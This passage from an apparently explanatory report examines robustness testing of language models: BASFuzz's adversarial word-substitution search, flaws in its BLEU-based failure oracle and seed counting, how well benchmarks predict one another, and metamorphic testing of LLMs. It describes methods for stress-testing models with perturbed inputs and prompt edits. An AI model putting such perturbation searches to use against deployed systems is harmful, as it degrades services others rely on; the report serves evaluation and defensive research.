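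BASFuzz's clearest advantage over MORPHEUS is that it changes much less of the input, 3.7% of the words on average against 17.4%. It is also faster, taking about seven minutes to find each failure, compared with more than 40 for MORPHEUS. Even so, a run of 1,000 seeds would take about four days if the program worked through them one at a time, which helps to explain why studies of this kind cover so few tasks. Xiao and colleagues left out genetic algorithms and similar methods because these took more than 500 minutes per failure.

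GreedyFuzz found failures for only 2% to 9% of the translation seeds, depending on the language and model, but for up to 74% of the classification seeds. TextFooler and PWWS also use greedy search, yet on classification they succeeded about twice as often as GreedyFuzz. Something other than greedy search must be limiting GreedyFuzz, so its 85% loss is weak evidence about testing methods in general.

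ABS trailed BASFuzz by five points on classification and by 15 points on translation. Both methods were tested with the same oracle within each task, so the wider gap suggests that a method can do well on labels and less well on free text. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since Xiao and colleagues tuned the settings of BASFuzz but kept the other methods at their published settings.

### A changed label and a low BLEU score

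BASFuzz counts a failure in classification when the label changes, and in translation when the BLEU score drops below 0.2. Xiao and colleagues take this threshold from earlier work on testing translation software.

BLEU starts from a precision P_n for each phrase length n from one to four words, which is the share of the translation's phrases that the reference also contains. A phrase can't count more often than it appears in the reference, so a translation that repeats "the" ten times gains little. The score is

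BLEU = BP × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes translations that are shorter than the reference. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the translation.

For example, suppose the reference translation is "The company may end the contract if the supplier delivers late." One translation is faithful but worded differently: "If the supplier delivers behind schedule, the firm is entitled to terminate the agreement." Another changes only one word of the reference: "The company must end the contract if the supplier delivers late." The scores below ignore capitals and punctuation.

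| Translation | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 6/14 | 3/13 | 2/12 | 1/11 | 0.197 |
| "must" for "may" | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 5/8 | 0.742 |

Neither translation is shorter than the reference, so BP is 1 for both. The paraphrase falls just below the threshold and counts as a failure, which is a false alarm. The other translation passes easily, although it turns a permission into an obligation.

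The paraphrase would have done even worse with "is late" in place of "delivers behind schedule". It would then share no four-word phrase with the reference, which would make P₄, and therefore the whole score, zero. Some programs avoid this by "smoothing", which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers. NLTK, a popular language-processing library, doesn't smooth by default, and the BLEU test in TextAttack calls its function without smoothing and with a single reference. The BASFuzz paper doesn't mention smoothing. Zeros are a particular problem for single sentences, because BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where a few odd scores matter less.

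The search makes false alarms more likely than in a random sample of translations. It looks for changes that lower BLEU, and an easy way to lower BLEU is to get the model to use different but equally good wording. The reference translation also stays the same when the source sentence changes. If the search replaces the German word for "contract" with one closer to "arrangement", a model that translates the new word accurately will lose several phrase matches with the reference.

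High transfer rates between models are therefore as ambiguous here as they were for ABFS, because every good translator will score badly on an altered sentence that no longer matches its reference. Depending on the language, 84% to 90% of the altered inputs that made Phi-4 fail also pushed Llama-3-70B's score below the threshold.

To estimate false alarms, Xiao and colleagues again count grammatical errors in the altered inputs. BASFuzz averaged 12.5 errors per successful test, the fewest of any method, but the count doesn't measure whether the translation was wrong. Someone who reads both languages would have to check a sample for that, and the study included no such check.

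### Failures that start in the prompt

Like the group's earlier methods, BASFuzz can change words in the prompt, and Xiao and colleagues name "Please", "translate" and "German" as words it may replace. Some of those changes alter the task. If "translate" became "interpret", a model might reasonably add an explanation, and the extra words would lower its BLEU score. If "English" became another language, even a good translation would score close to zero.

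One experiment on Phi-4 suggests that the prompt matters a lot. Xiao and colleagues replaced the multilingual dictionary with the ordinary WordNet, which they describe as covering only English. The search still succeeded on 59.9% of the Russian seeds, compared with 69.9% for the full method. An English dictionary contains no Cyrillic words, so if the program used only that dictionary, nearly all of those successes must have come from changes to the prompt.

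As in the earlier studies, the success rates don't separate these failures from those that start in the text itself. Running the search once with the prompt fixed and once with the sentence fixed would separate them, and would help the shop decide whether to rewrite its prompt or find a better model.

### Which seeds count

The two means, 77.7% for translation and 78.3% for classification, aren't on the same scale, so their closeness doesn't show that LLMs are about equally fragile on both kinds of task.

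One reason is that translation failures depend on a chosen cutoff, a BLEU score of 0.2, whereas a classification failure is simply a changed label. With a cutoff of 0.3, every method would have found at least as many failures, and with 0.1, no more than it did. Translations also start at different distances from the cutoff. One that starts at 0.22 needs to lose only about 0.02 to fail, while one that starts at 0.70 needs to lose about 0.50.

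Another reason is that seeds can fail before the search changes anything, because a good translation can score below 0.2, as the paraphrase above did. A tester could count such a seed as a success for the testing method, count it as no success, or leave it out. The BASFuzz paper defines N as the total number of input texts but doesn't specify how it treats these seeds.

Some evidence suggests that BASFuzz leaves such seeds out. AORTA left them out, and BASFuzz takes its success rate from the TextAttack toolkit, whose *goal function result* module has a separate status for skipped seeds. TextAttack also allows skipping by default, according to its *Goal Functions API Reference*.

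The results also suggest that seeds that already failed were not counted as successes. If they had been, every method would have scored at least the model's failure rate on unaltered sentences. GreedyFuzz scored only 2.3% for German on Yi-1.5-34B. That would mean at most 2.3% of the model's ordinary translations fell below 0.2, which is hard to believe when each had only one reference to match.

The decimals in the success rates reported for BASFuzz on translation also show that at least some runs did not have 1,000 seeds in the denominator. The average of six runs with 1,000 seeds each can be 90.333% or 90.350%, but not 90.335%, and nearly all the reported rates are impossible in this way. The most likely explanation is that the program skipped some seeds.

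If so, the translation results cover only sentences that the model had translated in words fairly close to the reference. The paper does not make clear how many sentences that excludes, and the excluded share probably differs between translation and classification.

To fix this, testers should calculate the failure rate only from seeds that pass before any change, and report how many fail at that stage. Suppose the shop tests its contract translator on 1,000 sentences. Before any change, 250 translations score below 0.2, and the search then pushes another 600 below that threshold. Counting all the failures gives a rate of 85%. Dividing the 600 new failures by all 1,000 seeds gives 60%, and dividing them by the 750 that initially passed gives 80%. The 80% figure best measures the search's effect, as long as testers also report that 25% of the seeds failed at the start.

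This makes the denominators comparable, but a low BLEU score still doesn't mean the same thing as a wrong label. To make the two equivalent, testers would also need to report results at several thresholds and have people check some of the failures.

### How much the six datasets cover

Adding translation improved on the earlier studies because it exposed a weakness in ABS and ABFS that three classification datasets had not shown. Using three language pairs added less, since the methods rank in almost the same order for Czech, German and Russian. Only ABFS and VFA, whose means are nearly equal, change places. A second text-generation task would probably have been more useful for comparing methods than a third language.

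All three pairs come from the same competition and involve the same task, translating into English. Xiao and colleagues overstate the case when they say that translation fully reflects the flexibility of generation tasks. A translation has to convey what the source says, so a reference gives at least a rough idea of the right answer. A reply to an angry customer can take many more forms, so BLEU would be nearly useless for judging it.

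Classification likewise has to represent language understanding as a whole. The study includes no questions about a passage and no inference task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, although Xiao and colleagues mention inference as a typical understanding task.

The BASFuzz paper acknowledges that all its languages belong to the Indo-European family, so the results may not represent more distant languages or those with logographic writing, such as Chinese. It responds that the multilingual WordNet supports dozens of languages, that the embedding model works across languages, and that BASFuzz came first in every setting tested. This is a good argument that the tool could run on Chinese or Japanese, but it isn't evidence of how often the tool would find failures there or whether it would still beat the other methods.

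The models' age is another limit. All five date from 2024 and are several generations behind the current ones, so the success rates can't show how often a search like this would break a translator that a shop might install today. Romanou and colleagues tested commercial models from 2025, but they used multiple-choice questions and didn't search for the worst change, so their results can't show this either.

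## What six datasets can say about tasks that were not tested

Suppose the shop also wants an LLM to write replies to customers. None of the six BASFuzz datasets covers that task, so the shop would have to assume that a model that does well on translation and classification will also do well on replies. The published results allow a rough check of this kind of assumption, by seeing how well the translation results alone predict the classification results.

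### From translation to classification

The table shows the mean success rate of the BASFuzz search on each model, separately for the three translation datasets and the three classification datasets. Rank 1 is the most robust model, with the lowest rate. The means, ranks and correlations are new calculations from the rates that Xiao and colleagues published for each dataset.

| Model | Translation, % | Rank | Classification, % | Rank | Rank difference | Squared |
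|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 69.1 | 1 | 85.5 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 2 | 71.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 73.8 | 3 | 80.8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.3 | 4 | 72.3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 87.2 | 5 | 81.8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Phi-4 was the most robust of the five models on translation and the least robust on classification. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. With m models and rank differences d, it is

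ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m × (m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 22) / (5 × 24) = −0.1

A value so close to zero means that the translation ranking would have been no help in predicting the classification ranking.

The same calculation for each pair of datasets shows a clearer pattern. The correlation is between 0.3 and 0.9 when both datasets involve the same type of task, and between −0.6 and −0.1 for the nine pairs that combine a translation dataset with a classification dataset. Results on Czech would have given the shop a fair idea of the results on German but misled it about the results on financial news.

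Three other search methods in the study also covered both types of task. The correlation between the two mean rankings is −0.7 for ABS, −0.9 for ABFS and 0.1 for GreedyFuzz. Phi-4 ranked as the most robust model on translation under all four methods, and as the least robust on classification under all except GreedyFuzz. These results aren't independent, because all four methods used the same models, datasets and oracles.

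Five models are also very few. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, about one time in 12. A single model can also determine the result. Without Phi-4, the BASFuzz correlation is 0.8.

The different oracles could explain part of Phi-4's reversal. If Phi-4's translations start well above the BLEU cutoff, its low success rate is partly due to wording close to the reference. The reversal is a good reason not to assume that robustness on one type of task carries over to another, but it doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

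### Sampling items and sampling datasets

BASFuzz found failures for an average of 77.3% of Phi-4's seeds across the six datasets. With 1,000 seeds per dataset, that figure is precise for these six, but it is a much less precise estimate for language tasks in general, because six different datasets would have given a different average.

A simple formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For k datasets with n items each, the variance of the mean is

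Var(mean) = σ_d² / k + σ_i² / (k × n)

Here σ_d is how much the true success rate varies between datasets, and σ_i is how much the result varies between items within a dataset. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the mean and the value it estimates.

Phi-4's six success rates range from 64.6% to 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Very little of that spread comes from sampling 1,000 items per dataset. At a success rate of 77%, the standard error for one dataset is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a σ_d of about 10.6 points. The next table applies the formula to several possible designs.

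| Datasets | Items in each | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 6 | unlimited | 4.3 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 500 | 3.1 |

Adding a seventh dataset lowers the standard error by 0.32 points, while adding unlimited items to the existing six would lower it by only 0.03. Using twelve datasets of 500 items each lowers it more than either change and needs the same 6,000 searches as the original design. It takes more preparation, because each new task needs its own prompt and oracle.

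Items within a benchmark can be fairly redundant even when the tasks are long and varied. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) ran a coding model on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. The share of tasks it solved was within 0.8 percentage points of its share on the full set, and the cost fell from $225 to $47. This is one favourable example, and the tasks were selected to cover different categories, but it suggests that a tester can often use fewer items and spend the savings on another dataset.

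How much the dataset matters depends on the model. The standard deviation across the six datasets is 9.4 points for Llama-3-70B but only 3.2 for Mistral-7B. Mistral's results happen to be similar on all six, which nobody could have known from testing only one.

When a tester compares two models, any difficulty that a dataset poses equally for both cancels out, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how much the gap between them varies across datasets. Six datasets are too few to be confident about whether Phi-4 or Mistral is more robust overall. Phi-4's success rate is 5.5 points higher on average, which would favour Mistral, but the standard error of the average gap is 4.6 points. The gap ranges from 4.7 points in Phi-4's favour on German to 20.1 points in Mistral's favour on film reviews.

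The datasets were not a random sample from the tasks of interest, although all of these standard errors are calculated as if they were. A seventh dataset from the same translation competition would probably resemble the three already used, so it would add less information than the formula implies.

For a claim about all kinds of language tasks, it may be more realistic to treat Phi-4's six results as a sample of two task types, translation and classification. About 71% of the variation among the results is between these two types, although some of that comes from their different oracles. The standard error calculated from the two types' means, 69.1% and 85.5%, is about 8 points, compared with 4.4 when the six results are treated separately. The usual 95% interval would extend below 0% and above 100%, so these results provide almost no information about a third type of task, such as writing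 replies.

### What a larger study of agent leaderboards found

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) makes the same kind of calculation with far more data. It examines leaderboards for agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. In the shop's case, the prompt and the code around the model play a similar role.

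The main data, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, cover 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, including web searches, airline customer service and programming. The runs used 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. Each run's outcome was either solved or not solved.

Hardy and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits the variation in these outcomes into parts. Some models do better everywhere, some do better only on a particular benchmark or task, and some do better only with a particular scaffold. The method comes from generalizability theory, which researchers developed for psychological and educational tests. It calculates the reliability of a ranking of models as

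reliability = M / (M + S + B/k + I/N)

M is the variance of the differences between models that persist across benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds. S, B and I stand for variation that can distort the ranking: S from advantages with a particular scaffold, B from advantages on a particular benchmark, and I from advantages on a particular task plus leftover noise. This simplified version assumes one scaffold, with k benchmarks and N tasks in total. Reliability is 1 when the ranking reflects only persistent differences and 0 when it reflects none.

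The study's average estimates are roughly M = 0.61, S = 0.13, B = 0.57 and I = 4.06. With 900 tasks from one benchmark, the formula gives a reliability of 0.46. Spreading the same 900 tasks over nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75. Using only 90 tasks, ten from each benchmark, still gives 0.72, whereas a single benchmark could not exceed 0.46 with any number of tasks. These figures are rough but close to the study's own projections of 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine.

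Adding unlimited tasks to a single benchmark would have improved the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153, mainly because models that did well with one scaffold often did less well with another. More tasks can't average out those differences.

Reliability was much higher for complete systems than for the underlying models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold on one benchmark, it was between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. This is encouraging for a shop that wants to compare two finished versions of its email sorter on one well-defined task, but less so for anyone who wants to infer a general ranking of models from such a test.

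The study checked its estimates of model ability against four other agent benchmarks. The estimates had a mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 with those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The leaderboards are also incomplete, since each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on just one benchmark. The calculation also treats the nine benchmarks as draws from a wider population of similar ones, the same convenient assumption as before. The study measured whether agents solved tasks, so its figures can't be applied directly to robustness. The advantage of adding benchmarks should still hold wherever models have strengths specific to one benchmark, as Phi-4 seems to.

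### The case for a few benchmarks

Many researchers have found, apparently to the contrary, that a model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others. If so, a few well-chosen benchmarks should predict scores on the rest.

The strongest evidence comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table, and tried to predict the empty cells. Their method, BenchPress, starts from how good the model is on average and how hard the benchmark is. It then adds a correction based on two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark:

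predicted score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁ × v₁) + (u₂ × v₂)

The u's describe the model and the v's describe the benchmark, and for percentage scores the sum is on a log-odds scale. Using more than two pairs of numbers made the predictions worse. The main pattern in the scores is general ability, since models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on nearly all the others. A weaker pattern separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for web research and competition mathematics.

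When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's known scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points. If two models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, the predictions put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. When only five benchmarks were revealed, including tests of graduate-level science and competitive programming, the median error over a model's known scores was 3.93 points. This last figure understates the error, because it counts the five revealed scores as perfect predictions and the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same data.

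Other studies point the same way:

- Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a small number of underlying skills explained most of the results.
- In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.
- *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.99 between some pairs of mathematics benchmarks.

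*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses this to recommend choosing a set of benchmarks so that each one left out is well predicted by one in the set. If a college chemistry test predicts a high-school chemistry test, running the college test is enough. An unusual benchmark may be a poor choice under this rule because it doesn't predict any others, but a team whose own task is unusual in the same way would want to keep it.

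The correlations depend on which models are compared. Strong and weak models are easy to tell apart on almost any test, so including a wide mix of them makes benchmark scores correlate more strongly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between the subtasks of one benchmark, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size. *BenchScope* (2026) likewise treats the number of independent signals in a benchmark as dependent on the models tested. A team that has already narrowed its choice to a few similar models will get less help from a general ranking.

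None of this really contradicts the leaderboard study, which also found a persistent difference between models and needed several benchmarks to measure it well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their results show which scores can be inferred, and that a benchmark may still be worth running to find where a model fails.

### Accuracy or robustness?

Nearly all of this evidence is about accuracy. The 133 benchmarks in the largest study fall into categories such as mathematics, coding, factuality and safety, but no category covers robustness.

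Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that models answer more consistently on tasks they perform well on. One could then argue that if a few benchmarks predict accuracy, and accuracy predicts consistency, a few benchmarks should predict consistency too. They also found the link outside their own experiments when they reanalysed ToRR, a collection of ten datasets of questions about tables, mostly with free-form answers. Performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 across its datasets.

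That link is more useful for identifying safe tasks than for choosing a model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model were about one point apart in accuracy, but the larger gave the same answer across all 24 variants for 78% of the questions and the smaller for 56%. On ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 4% but the highest robustness score of 14 models, because it was so consistently wrong.

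Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also state that their conclusions do not cover strong attacks. Phi-4 is the only model tested in both their experiments and BASFuzz. It labelled 96% of their film reviews correctly, but the BASFuzz search found failures for 89% of the seeds it took from another set of film reviews.

Data from *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) allow a more direct test. The paper tested 23 models on three benchmarks before and after an LLM replaced words with synonyms. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, SQuAD has questions to be answered from a given passage, and AMEGA has questions about medical cases that require free-form answers. On average, the models lost 7.7 points out of 100 on MMLU and 1.25 points out of 50 on AMEGA.

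Their published table makes it possible to compare two rankings of the same 23 models. The first ranks them by their original scores, and the correlation between MMLU and AMEGA is 0.82. This is what the case for a few benchmarks would predict. The second ranks them by how many points they lost when the words changed, and the correlation drops to −0.1. Two of the smallest models scored no better than guessing on MMLU and so had nothing to lose. Leaving them out raises the second correlation only to about 0.2. (Both comparisons are new calculations from the table.)

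Some of this disagreement is noise. Many of the losses on AMEGA were too small to be statistically significant, which makes them hard to rank. The synonyms are also a problem because they can replace standard terms. In one example from the paper, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory in psychology, became "Ladder of necessities". A model may miss the altered answer because it no longer matches the standard name.

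The same caution applies to the finding that larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task, but a model with a high MMLU score has more points to lose. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points on MMLU and the much smaller gemma-3-1b lost 2.7, but those losses are about 16% and 20% of what each model scored above guessing.

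For many purposes, a model's score on the reworded questions matters more than how far the score fell. Swapping synonyms left the ranking of models almost unchanged on MMLU, with a Kendall's τ of 0.98, and τ was 0.89 on AMEGA. If the shop wants the model that gives the most correct answers to slightly reworded requests, ordinary accuracy scores are a reasonable starting point. They work less well when the candidates have similar scores. In tests on six open models, Romanou and colleagues found that even the mildest changes altered the ranking in about half of the tasks.

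It is not yet known whether a few datasets can predict how well models withstand a search like BASFuzz. Finding out would require a table like Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, but with success rates instead of accuracy scores, all measured using the same search and rules. The BASFuzz study provides 30 such results for its own method, compared with 2,604 scores in their table, and it uses a different oracle for each type of task. For now, a shop that wants to know how robust a model is at writing replies needs to test it on that task.

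## Checking the failures: metamorphic tests on four tasks

To test an LLM on its own task, the shop needs realistic inputs and a way to judge the outputs. Customers email it every day, so it has plenty of inputs, but nobody has recorded the right answer for each email. Metamorphic testing doesn't need these answers because it compares a program's outputs for related inputs. Software engineers introduced it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 70 studies that apply it to LLMs.

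### A rule in place of a right answer

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs should relate when inputs are related. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from natural language inference, a task in which the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The hypothesis was that a man is performing. GPT-4 answered "neutral", which was right because the man in the premise could have been playing at home. When the researchers paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered "entailment". A paraphrase should get the same answer, so a tester can tell that at least one of the two answers is wrong without knowing which.

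In symbols, a metamorphic relation is

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the program under test, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, R_i is the relation between the inputs, and R_o is the relation that should hold between the outputs. A test fails when R_i is true and R_o is false. In the example, R_i is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". The changed-label rule in RITFIS has the same form. Under other relations, the output should change, for instance when someone adds a "not" to the hypothesis.

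Once a tester has written a relation, they can apply it to any number of texts. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a tool that takes unlabelled texts, alters them and reports the cases that break a relation. The tool is meant for companies that run their own fine-tuned models. The shop could use last month's emails as seeds, since they would match its customers' requests and are unlikely to be in a model's training data. LLMORPH also doesn't change the prompt, so the failures it reports can't come from a reworded instruction, as some of BASFuzz's can.

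### From 1,024 papers to 36 relations

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 relations covering 24 tasks. They implemented 36, mainly those that were commonly used, suited several tasks or were easy to implement correctly. Ordinary code made simple changes such as typos, and an LLM, Hermes 2, made harder ones such as paraphrases. Hermes 2 was also one of the three models under test, along with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

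| Task | Dataset | Average words | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering from a passage | SQuAD2 | 137 | A short sentence or "unknown" |
| Natural language inference | SNLI | 20 | One of three labels |
| Sentiment analysis | SST-2 | 19 | A score |
| Relation extraction | Re-DocRED | 182 | How two people or things in a text are related |

The researchers chose these tasks because they cover a good range for testing language understanding, and the datasets because earlier papers often used them. Five of the six papers on free-form question answering, for example, had used SQuAD2. Popular datasets make it easier to compare results with earlier work, but they may also have been in the models' training data. That could explain why the models sometimes answered badly garbled inputs suspiciously well.

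The researchers drew 1,000 random examples from each dataset and ran about 560,000 tests in all. About three quarters of the tests were for question answering and inference, because inputs for those tasks have two parts, which the researchers altered separately and together.

### What labels caught and what they missed

On average, 18% of the tests violated their metamorphic relation. The datasets have labels, so the researchers could also check whether the model had answered the unaltered text correctly. The table gives approximate shares of all tests.

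| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

In 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the second answer was wrong in a similar way. The method's main weakness is that it can miss such consistent errors. For example, an email sorter that sent everything to the returns desk would pass every paraphrase test. Zheng and colleagues point out the same problem with models that repeat a false claim however the question is worded.

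In 11% of all tests, metamorphic testing found a failure that labelled testing missed. The paper's introduction wrongly describes this figure as a share of failures. These failures make up about half of the broken relations. Labelled testing missed them because it checked only the unaltered text. If a paraphrase keeps the right answer, the same label applies, so a tester with labels could have found many of these failures by checking both versions. The stronger argument for metamorphic testing is that it works without labels.

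### How many of the failures were real

In this study, the three authors manually checked 937 of the reported failures (the paper also gives the number as 967) and judged 62% to be real. The BASFuzz study did not include a manual check of its reported failures.

Faulty alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. One "misspelling" changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", so misunderstanding the question would hardly count as a failure. Other false alarms came from the way answers were compared. For free text, the program computed an embedding of each answer and treated two answers as equivalent if their similarity was at least 0.8. It often treated "unknown" and a longer admission of ignorance as different answers, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In relation extraction, 24% of the false alarms arose because more than one answer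 was correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

Multiplying the 18% failure rate by 0.62 gives a corrected rate of about 11%. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move this by only about half a point either way, but the correction is still rough because of how the researchers drew the sample. They took three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed constantly. The correct calculation is

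real failure rate = the sum over all combinations g of w_g × λ_g × p_g

where w_g is the combination's share of the tests, λ_g its failure rate and p_g the share of its failures that are real.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests with typos and 1,000 with rewording. The typos cause 50 failures, of which 90% are real, and the rewording causes 400, of which 40% are real. The reported failure rate is 450 out of 2,000, or 22.5%. If the shop checks equal numbers of failures from each group, it will find that about 65% are real and correct the rate to 14.6%. But there are only 45 + 160 = 205 real failures, a rate of 10.3%.

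In the study, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task, so an error of this kind could be large. Three failures per combination are also too few to estimate each p_g. The shop could avoid the problem by sampling at random from all the failures.

Even a perfect correction would only remove false alarms, and the tests would still miss cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

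### The same input twice

One of the 36 relations makes no change to the text. The program sends the same text twice and checks that the answers are equivalent. This relation failed in 10% of tests, which is a high baseline when the average failure rate is 18%. The relation that inserts a word failed in 17% of tests on the same four tasks, with almost the same number of cases. By this comparison, the inserted word accounts for about seven points, and the rest comes from random variation in the model's output and from the way the program compares answers.

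Cho and colleagues conclude that random variation is not a major concern. They reran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times and found that 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs. But only 28% failed in all ten, and they did not rerun the tests that had passed. The result for unchanged inputs suggests that random variation is a more serious problem than they conclude.

Repeating a test doesn't show whether a failure is real, either. Of the false alarms caused by faulty alterations, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures. A garbled question can make a model fail every time. It is more useful to measure how often unchanged inputs fail and report that rate alongside the others. The *perturber* catalogue includes an unchanged version of the text for this purpose.

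### Which relations worked on which tasks

| Change to the input | Expected output | Tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | All four | 10% |
| Change capitals | Same | All four | 10% |
| Replace letters with lookalike digits ("m33t") | Same | All four | 11% |
| Insert a word | Same | All four | 17% |
| Paraphrase | Same | All four | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | All four | 19% |
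| Make keyboard mistakes | Same | All four | 21% |
| Remove keywords | Different | All four | 39% |
| Join two premises that each imply the hypothesis | Same | Inference | 2% |
| Swap two names in a one-way relation | Opposite | Relation extraction | 80% |

Inserting a word or changing capitalization gave few false alarms on several tasks. False alarms from replacing words with synonyms depended more on the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings shouldn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may reasonably raise the sentiment score. Swapping names is a strong test but only makes sense for relation extraction. If the first person is the second's parent, swapping their names should change the answer from "parent" to "child".

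The average failure rate varied from 14% to 21% between models, from 12% to 32% between tasks and from 0% to 80% between relations. Cho and colleagues conclude that effectiveness depends much more on the relation and task than on the model. A tester with a limited budget would probably learn more from adding another task or relation than from adding a fourth model of the same generation. The three models were fairly similar in age, though, and a wider selection might have differed more. Part of the variation between tasks also comes from the oracle. Relation extraction had the highest failure rate, but it was also where the oracle most obviously rejected correct answers.

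Testers have to choose the task and the relation together, since a synonym test that suits one task can raise false alarms on another. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their system and track the failure rate over time. The trend is useful even with some false alarms, as long as their share stays about the same.

None of the four tasks requires long output. Inference has three possible labels, sentiment analysis needs a number, and the question-answering prompt specifies one short sentence. The catalogue includes 24 relations for translation, 17 for summarisation and 12 for dialogue, but the experiments used none of these tasks. False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for them, because even short free-form answers were hard to compare. Among eight earlier studies of translation software that the paper lists, the highest false-alarm rates ranged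 from 22% to 57%.

### Searching for the best perturbations

A tester could also let a program choose the relations. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, started with 240 relations and combined up to four in each test. They used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mix and alter the best sets found so far, to look for sets that caused many failures while processing little text. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on sentiment analysis, to represent classification, and summarisation, to represent generation.

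To discourage changes that destroy the meaning, the search multiplies a relation's failure rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In the paper's example, a relation with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with a higher failure rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11 scores 0.07. The score penalises garbled text but is less reliable for opposites such as "boosting" and "dampening", which can have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences.

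All four genetic algorithms beat random search. The best one needed 12 to 18 hours per run on sentiment analysis. The others needed about 3.5 to 6.4 hours, and one of them did nearly as well as the best. Hyun and colleagues call three changes "silver bullets" because they appeared among the top sets in every experiment: lookalike digits, added words and synonyms.

The results on LLMORPH's four tasks don't support that name. Lookalike digits caused failures in only 11% of tests, well below the average, and the other two changes were close to the average. The studies used different models and amounts of alteration, and lookalike digits may do more harm to sentiment analysis than to the other tasks. Still, a search finds the best relations for the tasks it runs on, so the shop would have to repeat the search on its own emails.

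Different kinds of perturbation may also be worth keeping even if some rarely cause failures. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 tests from 100 school mathematics problems, increasing the strength of each kind of change in steps. GPT-4o-mini broke down when the problem contained extra context, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. The stronger models coped with rewording, typos and new formatting, but all four models failed once conflicting instructions became strong enough. A test set containing only typos and synonyms would have missed these failures.

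### Checking automatically that the meaning survived

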